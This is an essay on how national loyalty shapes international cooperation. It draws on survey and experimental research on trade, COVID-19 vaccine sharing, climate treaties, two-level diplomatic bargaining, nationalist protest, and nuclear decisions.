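Fewer than half as many people made comments favouring Americans when both countries gained as when the United States lost. Some apparent nationalism in trade debates may therefore be a reaction to the belief that the country is getting a bad deal. Before the experiment, half of respondents thought trade helped employment in partner countries and hurt it in the United States, and only 11% thought it helped both. Mutz and Kim suggest that correcting the idea that trade is a contest is more promising than trying to remove favouritism towards compatriots.

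Correcting it might not be enough when the partner is a rival. Yeung and Quek (2022) ran a survey experiment during the trade war between China and the United States and found that relative gains did shape opinion when both sides were gaining. Mutz and Kim had instead varied whether the partner gained or lost, so an ordinary reluctance to see foreigners lose their jobs could have hidden a wish to be ahead. That wish is easier to detect when both sides gain and one gains more. Yeung and Quek's result also fits the suspicion that people care more about relative status when they have a rival in mind.

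Some people object to an unequal deal because it seems unfair, not because they want to dominate. They may refuse a treaty that gives the other side three times as much, but they would object just as much if the shares were reversed. In a negotiation, more equal terms would satisfy them but not someone who wants to win. People also disagree about what fairness requires. *Fairness According to Whom* (2025) argues that Black Americans understand political fairness differently from white Americans, and that this affects their views on trade.

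### Pride in different countries

National pride may mean different things in different countries. In Canada, people who are proud of their country tend to have more favourable views of immigration, according to research from Powers's book quoted in Henshall's *Shades of red, white and blue*. Those with weaker attachments were more likely to hold the anti-immigration views that scholars often associate with nationalism. The philosopher Will Kymlicka has written of Canada that "One is a good Canadian nationalist by being a good internationalist." Many Canadians take pride in peacekeeping and international law, partly because these distinguish them from Americans.

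A survey that pooled Canada with countries where prouder people are more hostile to immigrants could find no relationship, even if pride mattered in every country. Researchers have done most of this work in the United States, and applying their results to Canada would be just as misleading. Herrmann's study covered two countries, but both are rich Western democracies.

The same attitude can also lead to different policies within one country. In Mutz and Kim's experiment, Republicans were more supportive of trade than Democrats when only the United States gained, and Democrats were more supportive when both countries gained. Mutz later argued that some Americans who wanted their country to dominate became more favorable to trade once Donald Trump was president, because they now saw trade as a competition that the United States was winning. Their support would presumably last only as long as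 they thought the United States was ahead, since they hadn't become more cooperative.

### Whether these attitudes affect treaties

Survey respondents can support a treaty without giving up anything else they want, and most will never face that choice. Mutz and Kim also told participants exactly how many jobs each country would gain or lose. Voters almost never have such figures for a real agreement, so their beliefs about it may matter more than how they would judge it if they knew its effects.

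Some evidence links identification to what governments do. Powers cites a study of the 1996 conference at which EU governments negotiated treaty changes. Governments were more likely to support centralising foreign and security policy if a larger share of their public and opinion leaders identified as European. But the EU had only 15 members at the time, and countries with pro-European publics differed from the others in many ways, including how much they expected to gain from a common policy.

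Powers also cites a study of members of the German parliament. Those who identified more strongly as European were more willing to comply with EU laws that were costly for Germany. Willingness to comply is only an attitude, but these members vote on legislation.

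## What pandemics and climate change show about national loyalty

National loyalty probably made people somewhat more willing to follow public health rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, because those rules mostly protected their compatriots. Once vaccines arrived, the same loyalty gave governments a reason to keep doses at home. People who put compatriots first have less reason to support climate policy, since nearly all the benefit of one country's emissions cuts goes to foreigners and to people not yet born.

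### Protecting compatriots from COVID-19

*National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic* (Van Bavel, Cichocka and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 49,968 people in 67 countries, conducted mostly in the first months of the pandemic. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they identified with their nation, how closely they followed advice on distancing and hygiene, and how much they supported policies such as closing schools.

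People who scored one point higher than their compatriots on national identification scored about 0.13 points higher on each of the three health measures, a small difference. Most participants said they were already following the advice, with average scores above 8 out of 10. National identification, collective narcissism and political ideology together explained only 5% to 8% of the variation between individuals. Small changes in behaviour can still matter in an epidemic, because avoiding one infection also prevents those that would have followed from it.

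Collective narcissism had a correlation of 0.38 with national identification, so the researchers estimated the effects of both at once. People who scored one point higher on collective narcissism scored 0.06 points higher on hygiene and 0.03 points higher on support for policies, with practically no difference in distancing. The survey gives little sign that people preoccupied with their nation's image neglect these precautions, as the researchers had suggested they might.

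People don't always do what they say in surveys, so Van Bavel and colleagues also used Google's location data from 42 countries. In countries where people had reported more national pride and closeness to the nation, movement fell more in April and May 2020 (*r* = −0.40). But this pattern may partly reflect wealth or the strictness of lockdowns, because in the 67-country survey, people in less developed countries tended both to identify more with their nation and to support health measures more. The survey's results for individuals are more convincing because they compare people living under the same government, and the association was in the same direction in almost every country. Even in those results, following the rules together may have made people feel closer to their nation.

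Collective narcissism matters more when a policy forces a choice between the nation's image and its people's health. Someone who scores high on it may wash their hands as often as their neighbours do but still reject foreign help that their country needs. In *A Small Price to Pay*, Britons who scored high were more opposed to cooperating with the European Union on medical equipment. Americans who scored high were more opposed to COVID-19 testing, which would have revealed more cases, and more in favour of releasing an untested vaccine to beat other countries. Concern about the country's reputation statistically accounted for these relationships.

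### Sharing vaccines with other countries

Rich countries put themselves first in the 2009 flu pandemic. *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries* (Kumar, Quinn and colleagues, 2012) recounts that these countries ordered vaccine in advance and left poorer countries to depend on donations. Much the same happened with COVID-19. By the end of 2021, about 75% of people in high-income countries had received two doses, compared with less than 2% in many low-income countries.

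Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in 152 countries to estimate how many deaths more sharing could have prevented. In their "full sharing" scenario, countries pool all doses from the start of 2021 and divide them according to how many people in each country still need one. They estimated that this would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year if people and governments had otherwise behaved as they did. For comparison, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that actual vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, although the two models use different death counts.

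Deaths fell by 39% in low-income countries but rose by 22% in high-income ones. Giving priority to older people reduced these changes to a 30% fall and a 16% rise, because rich countries have older populations and would have kept more of the doses.

Moore and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sharing according to need benefits everyone. That depends on rich countries keeping restrictions for longer to make up for the doses they gave away. With this change, the simulated death rate fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people worldwide, nearly three times the reduction from sharing alone. In the model, fewer infections led to fewer new variants, and the Delta variant never appeared as long as total infections stayed below about 35% of the world's population. The researchers based this link between infections and variants on the actual pandemic, which happened only once, so the estimate is much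 less certain than the 1.3 million. Rich countries would also have had to accept more months of closed restaurants and cancelled visits.

A government that cared only about its own citizens could have had good reason to hoard vaccines. *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations* models two similar countries with a lot of travel between them, only one of which makes a vaccine. For the values the researchers chose, the producer had the fewest deaths when it reduced travel and kept every dose until it had vaccinated its whole population. They had expected sharing to benefit the producer by reducing the infections that travellers bring home, but this effect was small for those values.

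But few people care only about compatriots. In the universalism survey by Cappelen and colleagues, people on average valued a gain to a foreigner at about 0.6 times the same gain to a compatriot. A government that applied that weight to lives would send a dose abroad whenever it would prevent more than 1.67 times (1/0.6) as many deaths there as at home. It would vaccinate its own elderly citizens first, but it would vaccinate foreigners in their seventies before healthy compatriots in their twenties, because COVID-19 was many times as dangerous to the old.

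One of Moore's scenarios comes close to this rule, with each country starting to share once it has offered two doses to everyone aged 65 or over. This scenario and full sharing produced the largest gains. The gains by the end of 2021 were much smaller when countries waited until they had given everyone two doses, because by then the virus had already spread widely in poorer countries. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* also found that timing mattered. In its model of 20 poorer countries, getting the same number of doses as early as rich countries did would have prevented 6% to 50% of deaths, depending on the country.

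So rich governments seem to have favoured their own citizens much more than the average survey respondent would have. People may be less generous with vaccines than with hypothetical money, but surveys about vaccines also found considerable support for sharing them. *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with more than 10,000 Germans that varied the features of possible policies. Most opposed the unequal distribution of vaccines. They supported funding on the scale of the most generous countries' contributions, though this was still probably less than a successful worldwide campaign needed.

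Many European politicians seem to have expected voters to punish them for giving vaccine doses away. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South*, an experiment in six European countries, found solid support for a fairer distribution, which suggests that this fear was exaggerated. The researchers thought support might grow once vulnerable people at home had received boosters. If so, many Europeans wanted to protect compatriots at risk first and foreigners at risk soon afterwards, which is close to the rule above.

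Willingness to donate vaccines also depends on which country needs them. In *Politics matters for individual attitudes toward vaccine donation*, people in the United States and Taiwan chose between pairs of invented countries that differed in cases, deaths, income, vaccination rate, diplomatic relations and political system. As the title indicates, their choices depended on politics as well as need. A shared weakness of these surveys is that hardly anyone who approved of donating doses had to give up their own appointment.

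### The WHO pandemic agreement

Governments have since tried to agree on rules for the next pandemic. On 20 May 2025, the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It does not bind any country yet, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and would get quick and fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

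Work on the annex has been slow. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to those leaders to help finish it. In September, one of the agreement's architects said further delay could endanger the process, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November the member states recommitted to having the text ready for the May 2027 assembly.

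National hostility does not seem to be the main cause of the delay. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegates from both rich and poor countries called the atmosphere at the September talks calm. They disagreed about what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and which pathogens the rules should cover. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. A country that expects to supply virus samples and one whose companies expect to make the vaccines would have to bargain over these points even if their citizens felt no hostility toward each other.

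National feeling is easier to see in the decisions to leave WHO. Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, he criticised WHO's handling of COVID-19 and complained that the United States paid far more than China, which has a much larger population. Argentina's government announced its withdrawal in February 2025, citing national sovereignty. The comparison with China is consistent with concern about a country's standing relative to a rival, but it is also an ordinary complaint about an unfair bill. Leaders' stated reasons are also weak evidence of what voters feel.

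### What people want from a climate treaty

*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012; final version 2013) used a conjoint experiment to study public opinion on climate treaties. The 8,500 participants, from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, each made four choices between two possible treaties. The treaties' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

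| Change to the treaty | Effect on the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP | −10 |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
| High penalty for missing targets, instead of none | −5 |

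Cost had the largest effect on support, which fell roughly in line with it. At 1% of GDP, an average American household would pay $107 a month. But wide participation could make up for much of this loss of support. According to the table, going from 20 participating countries to 160 would more than offset a doubling of the cost from 0.5% to 1% of GDP.

People had at least two reasons to want more countries involved. The number of countries mattered about twice as much to those who strongly supported climate cooperation in general, presumably because a larger treaty would cut emissions more. It also mattered nearly twice as much to people who had matched a partner's generosity in a game with gift cards, which suggests a concern for reciprocity.

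Participants in all four countries, which are rich, disliked making only rich countries pay, but they were about as favourable to dividing the cost by *historical* emissions as by current ones. Rich countries produced nearly all of the historical emissions, so they would pay almost the whole bill then too. National self-interest therefore does not seem to explain the participants' preferences. Bechtel and Scheve suggest that people want developing countries to contribute something. Voters in rich countries also seem willing to accept a large share of the cost if the reason sounds fair.

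Good treaty design can win a lot of support. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reports that changing a treaty's features turned majority opposition into majority support in three of the four countries studied. In the United States, support rose from 29% to 47%. However, participants judged imaginary treaties that faced no opposing campaign. The experiment also did not measure national identification, so it does not show whether strong nationalists respond to design in the same way.

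Collective narcissists may respond differently. In Polish research led by the psychologist Aleksandra Cislak, collective narcissists were more likely to support logging in the ancient Białowieża Forest. In later work by Cislak and colleagues, they favoured campaigns to make their country look green over measures that would protect the environment. A treaty that publicly ranks countries by their climate efforts might appeal to them, but they may be satisfied if their government improves its ranking without cutting emissions.

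### Whether support depends on what other countries do

People can prefer a climate treaty with many members and still want their own country to act even if other countries don't join. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, used surveys from 26 countries to look for evidence that people would refuse to act unless others did. In the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% of respondents wanted to do as much as possible even if others did less. A survey of 16 countries, most of them developing, asked what the respondent's country should do if other countries reached an agreement, and what it should do if they did not. On average, 86% wanted action in both cases, and 8% wanted it only if the others agreed.

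Respondents can easily sound virtuous when answering questions like these, because "as much as possible" doesn't specify what they would have to give up. Tingley and Tomz checked for this as far as they could. In the 16-country survey, people who expected higher energy prices supported unconditional action at least as often as people who did not.

The researchers also asked 708 Americans, recruited online, what the United States should do if other countries raised or cut their use of fossil fuels. On a scale where 100 means a large American cut, the average answer was 53 if other countries made no change and above 70 if they made large cuts. The average stayed at 53 if other countries burned more. About as many respondents wanted the United States to make up for the extra pollution as wanted it to burn more too.

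This is surprising if people mainly want their country to be ahead, but most of these Americans apparently did not mind paying while rivals saved money, though the sample leaned heavily towards Democrats. Respondents were more willing to penalise countries in other ways. When a country broke an informal promise to cut emissions, 37% wanted to end trade with it, and this rose to 51% if it had signed a treaty. Only about 3% wanted the United States to burn more fuel in response.

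Later experiments also suggest that foreign action helps but is not essential. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout found that people were more willing to bear the costs of climate policy if other countries contributed too, according to ECONtribute, a German research cluster. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten of the largest emitters, in which foreign governments' pledges increased support for ambitious policy only when the pledges were unconditional. Governments often use conditional offers ("we will if you will") as bargaining tools, and these may be useful in private talks, but they don't seem to persuade foreign voters.

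### Misjudging what other people would pay

People also underestimate how many of their compatriots would help fight global warming. The Global Climate Change Survey interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. About 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which uses these data, treats the gap as a measure of pluralistic ignorance, which means being wrong about what most others think.

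Underestimating how many compatriots would pay could reduce cooperation, because people who guessed a higher share were more willing to pay themselves. Each additional percentage point in the guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing. If higher guesses caused this willingness, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise it by about 12 points. The true effect is probably smaller, since people tend to assume that others are like them, so those who would pay anyway may guess higher.

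This pessimism is about people's own compatriots, so coldness towards foreigners can't explain it. People who take pride in their nation might even be glad to learn that it is more public-spirited than they thought. But willingness was lowest in the richest fifth of countries, at 62%, compared with 78% in the poorest fifth.

Many people in rich countries say they would accept a policy that sends money abroad. For *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries about a global price on carbon emissions, with the revenue divided equally among everyone in the world. People who emit more than average would pay more than they get back, so most of the net cost would fall on richer countries. In a further survey of 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries, about three quarters of the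 Europeans and half of the Americans supported the plan, understanding what it would cost them.

Experiments by Fabre and colleagues indicated that support for the plan was sincere, and respondents preferred political programmes that included it to ones that did not. In a newer survey, Fabre (2025) found majorities in every country for nearly all the global policies he tested, including some that would redistribute 5% of the world's income. Support fell only slightly when fewer countries took part. It rose among people who came to see such policies as likely, so believing that a global policy has no chance may make it less likely to happen.

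These results seem too optimistic, given the furious protests against real carbon taxes. Bechtel and his co-authors warn in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* that support can fall quickly once a survey specifies the costs and who pays them. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017) argue in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* that support also depends partly on how much emissions cuts would cost the industry a person works in. Coal miners, for example, may have much more to lose from a treaty than teachers, even if they are no more nationalistic.

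### How much of the failure national feeling explains

People often treat free riding and national loyalty as rival explanations, but free riding between countries requires some national loyalty. Suppose there are many equal countries and each unit that one of them spends on a global public good produces *m* units of benefit, nearly all of it abroad. Its citizens should want to pay if

*w* × *m* > 1,

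where *w* is again the value they put on a foreigner's gain relative to a compatriot's. If they valued both equally, any project worth more than its cost would be worth paying for alone, and there would be little temptation to free ride.

The temptation does not require strong nationalism, though. At the average weight of 0.6, people should refuse projects that return less than 1.67 units for each unit spent, and support the rest. The cheapest ways of cutting emissions probably return much more than that, at least for people who give future generations much weight. Ordinary favouritism towards compatriots can therefore explain why countries skip marginal projects, but not why they have skipped so many good ones. Costs that fall on particular industries, doubts about whether others will pay, and badly designed treaties look more important in those cases.

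This calculation assumes that people weigh totals, which most of Mutz and Kim's participants did not do when American jobs were at stake. A climate treaty that closes a particular steelworks could meet the same resistance even if *m* is very high, and its opponents could easily appeal to national loyalty. Paying the workers who lose out might do more to prevent that resistance than asking voters to care about the whole world.

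The case for blaming national loyalty is stronger for vaccines. Doses were scarce, so helping a foreigner meant making a compatriot wait, and rich countries' governments put compatriots first even when foreigners were at far greater risk. Yet the surveys suggest that much of the public would have accepted earlier sharing, just as majorities say they would accept the carbon plan. *Encouraging findings on public acceptance of global climate policy*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, quotes Fabre as saying that the roles of misperception and interest groups in this gap between public support and policy are still unclear.

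## How national feeling reaches government policy

In surveys, majorities say they would pay for climate policy and share vaccines, yet their governments often do neither. Public opinion changes policy only when someone in power has a reason to act on it. National feeling can limit which agreements a leader can get approved, and it can make backing down in a dispute politically damaging. Leaders can also stir it up for their own purposes. They belong to the nation too, so their own idea of it may matter most in decisions the public hears about only later.

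### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators reach a tentative deal, and then each needs approval at home, which Putnam calls ratification. This can be a formal vote or the consent of ministries, trade unions or the public. Ratification doesn't require democracy. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

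A country's "win-set" contains every deal that would win approval there. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A large win-set makes overlap more likely, but a small one can be an advantage in bargaining, because the negotiator can say that voters would reject anything less.

Suppose countries A and B are discussing a shared early-warning system for epidemics. It costs 100 and is worth 80 to each of them, so neither would build it alone, and they have to agree on how much A will pay. In the table, γ is again the weight people put on their nation's status, defined here as its lead over the other country.

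| What voters want | Most A will pay | Most B will pay | Payments by A that both would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both publics want their country to gain | 80 | 80 | 20 to 80 |
| A's public also cares about its lead (γ = 1) | 60 | 80 | 20 to 60 |
| Both publics also care about their lead (γ = 1) | 60 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Both publics insist on gaining at least 10 more than the other | 45 | 45 | None |

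If negotiators meet in the middle of the range, A pays 50 in the first case and 40 in the second, so its voters' concern for status saves it 10. When both publics care about their lead, A pays 50 again. Both can still accept an equal split because it puts neither country behind. The talks fail only when both publics insist on coming out ahead, even though an equal split would leave each country 30 better off.

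Leaders rarely know these limits precisely. A leader who misjudges them may sign a deal in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Inspections and penalties can deter a government from cheating, but they do little if the legislature never ratifies the treaty. Other countries have particular reason to worry about this when negotiating with the United States, where 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but these were rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic political reasons.

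People in large, self-sufficient countries usually lose less when talks fail, so Putnam expected those countries to sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. This is a problem for managing global risks, because a treaty without the largest countries often achieves little.

Disagreement within a country can make agreement with other countries easier. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of voters would accept treaty X but not treaty Y, another 45% would accept Y but not X, and 10% would accept either, so each treaty could pass with 55%. If 90% of voters accepted only X, then only X could pass. An appeal to national unity may therefore make international agreement harder, even if it turns nobody against foreigners, by uniting the public behind one position and leaving the negotiator with nothing else to offer.

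Foreign pressure can also help leaders do what they already want. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government had favoured these policies for domestic reasons but could not get them through alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant while privately welcoming the pressure. This tactic is probably riskier in a country whose voters resent any concession to foreigners.

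### The cost of backing down

A leader who threatens another country in public and then gives way may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost, and a 1994 article by James Fearon made the idea central to the study of international crises. Audience costs make public threats more believable because bluffing becomes riskier, but they also make compromise harder. National feeling probably raises audience costs, since people who identify with the nation may feel humiliated by its retreat.

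Dictators can also lose public approval when they don't follow through on threats. For *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. Participants disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that it didn't carry out. A government that wants a quiet settlement may therefore be able to satisfy many nationalists with tough language, as long as it doesn't say exactly what it will do.

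A leader's reputation also affects how voters see a concession. According to a familiar argument, only a president as anti-communist as Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China without seeming weak. *The Ratification Premium* accepts the core of this argument but holds that dovish presidents can escape the problem, for example by striking deals with other politicians.

### When China allows nationalist protest

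In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Weiss argues that China's government only partly controls nationalist protests, and that this makes them useful in diplomacy. Demonstrators who begin by denouncing Japan or the United States may turn on their own leaders for being weak, and breaking up a patriotic crowd is also risky. Allowing a protest therefore shows resolve, because it makes concessions riskier for the government, while stopping one shows that the government is willing to anger its own nationalists to reach a settlement.

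The Chinese government treated protest differently in two crises with the United States. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government let students demonstrate. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and China held the American crew. The government forbade demonstrations and told American diplomats it did not want a major confrontation. The two sides then reached a compromise that saved face for both.

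In *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), an interview with The Diplomat, Weiss also explains why some sensitive disputes have produced few protests. She said protests over Taiwan could have alienated Taiwanese voters and forced the Chinese government into military action. In 2014, after China moved an oil rig into disputed waters, rioters in Vietnam killed several Chinese workers, but Chinese media played the story down. China already controlled the nearby islands, so Weiss suspected it had no need to show more resolve.

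Her work draws on more than 170 interviews with activists, officials and others, and covers protests that the authorities prevented as well as those that took place. One activist told her that "the government uses us when it suits their purpose." But the authorities might also stop a protest just to keep order, not to send foreigners a message. Wallace and Weiss, who studied 377 anti-Japanese protests in 208 Chinese cities, argue that local officials' fear of instability helps explain where protests happen. A foreign diplomat who sees no protests in Beijing therefore cannot be sure what the national leadership intends.

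Leaders elsewhere also use nationalism, but they can't invent grievances at will. *The Future Is History*, a study of Europe since Napoleon, found more rebellions among national groups that could plausibly claim to have lost self-rule or unity. Territorial claims and military disputes between states were also more common where a group could plausibly claim such a loss, though only under governments that openly promoted nationalist views. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that propaganda works best when it draws on real history.

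### Evidence from football and national holidays

It is hard to show that nationalism causes conflict, because conflict also causes nationalism. Leaders who expect a war tend to praise the nation beforehand, so a rise in patriotic speeches before wars is weak evidence that nationalism causes war. Researchers need to study surges of national feeling that are unrelated to tensions abroad.

The political scientist Andrew Bertoli found a natural experiment in World Cup qualification. Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) explains that he picked out 142 cases between 1958 and 2010 in which a country qualified or missed out by no more than two points. Luck largely decides such close results, so the two groups should be alike on average. They did have similar politics, economies, populations and records of aggression. Bertoli then counted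 the military disputes that each country started, including threats and displays of force as well as attacks. Countries that went to the World Cup started many more disputes afterwards than countries that narrowly missed out.

The effect came from countries where football is the most popular sport, as one would expect if national feeling were responsible. Bertoli reported, for an earlier version of the study, that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect was larger in non-democracies, and he found a similar one among 78 countries that barely qualified for or barely missed regional championships.

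Bertoli also looked at countries that played each other at the World Cup. The number of these pairs with at least one dispute rose from nine before the tournament to 14 afterwards, and their total number of disputes rose from nine to 21. Five extra pairs could easily be a coincidence, so the comparison between qualifiers and non-qualifiers is more convincing.

World Cup matches may affect trade as well. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) reports an estimate by Bertoli and George Yin that competing in the group stage made a drop in trade between two countries 12% more likely. In *Politics on the Podium*, Bertoli writes that the losers seem to have imported less from the countries that beat them. If so, a football defeat can reduce trade that benefits both countries, even though their interests haven't changed.

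Football may be a special case, because fights between fans can grow into diplomatic rows. Gruffydd-Jones raised this objection in *Dangerous Days* and instead studied national days, which fall on the same date each year whatever is happening abroad. Between 1991 and 2010, military disputes were almost 30% more likely in the two months after a country's main national day than during the rest of the year. Public holidays that do not celebrate the nation had no such effect.

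That result also has weaknesses. Ko (2018), in *Article Review 92*, points out that Gruffydd-Jones treated every day in every country as a separate observation, making it easier to find a statistically significant effect. Gruffydd-Jones's main case study, of China and Japan, also involved no fighting. During their 2012 dispute over a group of islands, Chinese nationalism peaked on a war anniversary, but the Chinese government reduced news coverage and began to disperse protesters.

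Ko later argued in *Popular Nationalism and War* that a nationalistic public can restrain its leaders. Ko claims that popular nationalism leads to war only when leaders are very confident of complete victory or are politically vulnerable. Otherwise, leaders tend to avoid using force, presumably because the public would not forgive a defeat. But a leader who avoids war for this reason may also avoid the concessions that a treaty requires.

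### Leaders' own ideas of the nation

Governments often make decisions about nuclear weapons in secret, with little public pressure either way. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that these decisions depend on how leaders see their nation. He used the term "oppositional nationalists" for leaders who consider their nation at least the equal of its main rival and think the two have fundamentally opposed interests and values. In his account, fear of the rival makes these leaders want a bomb, and pride makes them believe their country can build one and cope with the consequences.

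Leaders who feel only the fear are more likely to look for a powerful ally. Those who feel only the pride may want advanced nuclear technology without wanting a bomb. Hymans put Argentina's leaders, including its military rulers, in this group. They built up a nuclear industry and resisted foreign controls on it, which many outsiders took as a sign that they wanted weapons. In Hymans's theory, as in Powers's account of nations that see themselves as communities of equals, proud nationalists need not be aggressive.

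Hymans inferred these attitudes from leaders' speeches and compared decisions in Argentina, Australia, France and India. Australia's policy changed with its leaders. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, while Gough Whitlam ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty soon after taking office in December 1972. In India, Atal Bihari Vajpayee ordered nuclear tests within two months of becoming prime minister in 1998, although India had faced a nuclear-armed China since 1964.

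The Indian case is less clear because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and, by most accounts, had usable weapons before Vajpayee took office, so earlier prime ministers were responsible for much of the decision. Four countries are also few for a general theory, and speeches are an imperfect guide to what leaders believe. A leader may describe a rival as an enemy because the rival is dangerous, and that danger could explain both the speech and the decision to build a bomb.

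Other scholars explain the same decisions without appealing to national identity. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro emphasise security threats and the protection that allies provide. Etel Solingen argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from a weapons programme. These explanations can be combined with Hymans's, since a threat may matter more to a leader who already sees the rival as an enemy. Hymans's theory is most useful where leaders of the same country, facing much the same threat, chose differently.

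### Whether cooperation requires weaker national loyalty

National feeling can narrow the range of acceptable agreements and sometimes make conflict more likely. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay by a doctoral student in international relations, argues for working with states as they are rather than trying to weaken national feeling. It argues that governments will cooperate if it serves their national interest, and that treaties can ensure it does by punishing cheats and linking issues. For example, a country that breaks an arms agreement might face higher tariffs.

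The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, fits this view well because it did not require anyone to become less patriotic. American officials expected that cutting the chemicals would prevent enough skin cancer at home to be worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The essay recommends proposing policies that reduce states' economic and military power as little as possible. Such policies are easier to adopt, but this approach excludes some that might work best. Governments usually define the national interest as near-term power and wealth, according to the essay, but that definition can change. Great powers once thought colonies were essential to their interests, and few governments think so now.

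Liberal nationalists argue that weaker national loyalty could make cooperation harder. The philosopher David Miller, in *On Nationality* (1995), holds that democracy and the welfare state need trust between people who will never meet, and that a common nationality helps create it. People accept a tax or a lost election more easily if they expect their compatriots to do the same when their turn comes. Yael Tamir, a political theorist and former Israeli education minister, argues in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) and *Why Nationalism* (2019) that people make sacrifices for a community they feel is their own and expect to outlast them, and that global institutions cannot inspire that feeling.

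If Miller and Tamir are right, governments need national loyalty to carry out international agreements. To meet a climate treaty, a government may close mines in one region to protect farms in another, and it needs the miners to accept the decision as legitimate. A government that can't persuade its citizens to make sacrifices for one another can contribute little to international agreements.

The evidence for this is mixed. People who identified more with their nation reported following COVID-19 rules more closely, which supports Miller and Tamir. But Shayo found that such people tend to want less redistribution. In the six-country public goods game, they did not give more to compatriots than other people did. Football again provides some of the better evidence. Bertoli describes research that found important victories in the Africa Cup of Nations reduced civil conflict and increased trust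 between ethnic groups. Another study found that winning strengthened bonds between compatriots but worsened attitudes towards refugees.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave the best-known reply to the nationalists in her 1994 essay *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*. She argued that a person's first allegiance should be to humanity, because the country where someone is born is a morally irrelevant accident. She thought people could still keep their local ties. In her view, parents may spend more time on their own children because children do better when particular adults look after them, not because those children are worth more. By the same reasoning, people may do more for their compatriots, but only as a practical way to divide the work of helping everyone. Nussbaum also thought that students who learned to see themselves as world citizens would be better at solving problems that cross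 borders, such as pollution.

A practical division of labour has to work for everyone, and the present one does not. A child in a rich country has a government that can buy vaccines, while a child in a very poor one may not. Miller accepts that all people have basic rights that foreigners must respect, but he can reply that this is less than what people owe their compatriots. Nussbaum later moved closer to the nationalists, arguing in 2008 for a patriotism that is open to the rest of the world, partly because abstract principles rarely move people to make sacrifices. Both sides now allow some special concern for compatriots, but they still disagree about whether it has value in itself and how much harm to foreigners it can excuse.

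Tamir's appeal to democratic consent is weakest when a policy affects people who have no vote on it. American emissions help raise the seas around Bangladesh, but Bangladeshis cannot vote in American elections. If a government needs its citizens' consent before imposing a sacrifice on them, it is hard to see why it needs no consent before imposing a loss on foreigners. Foreigners at least have governments that can bargain for them, but people not yet born have no one to represent them in either part of Putnam's game unless living people choose to do so.

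Caring equally about everyone alive would not solve this problem. Suppose a policy costs a country 100 units and prevents 40 units of harm to its living citizens, 30 to living foreigners and 400 to future people. Voters who value foreigners' gains 60% as much as their own, and ignore future people, would count a benefit of 58. If they valued foreigners equally, they would count 70, which is still less than the cost, and should reject the policy. If they kept valuing foreigners' gains at 60% but also valued future people's gains at just over a tenth of their own, they would support it.

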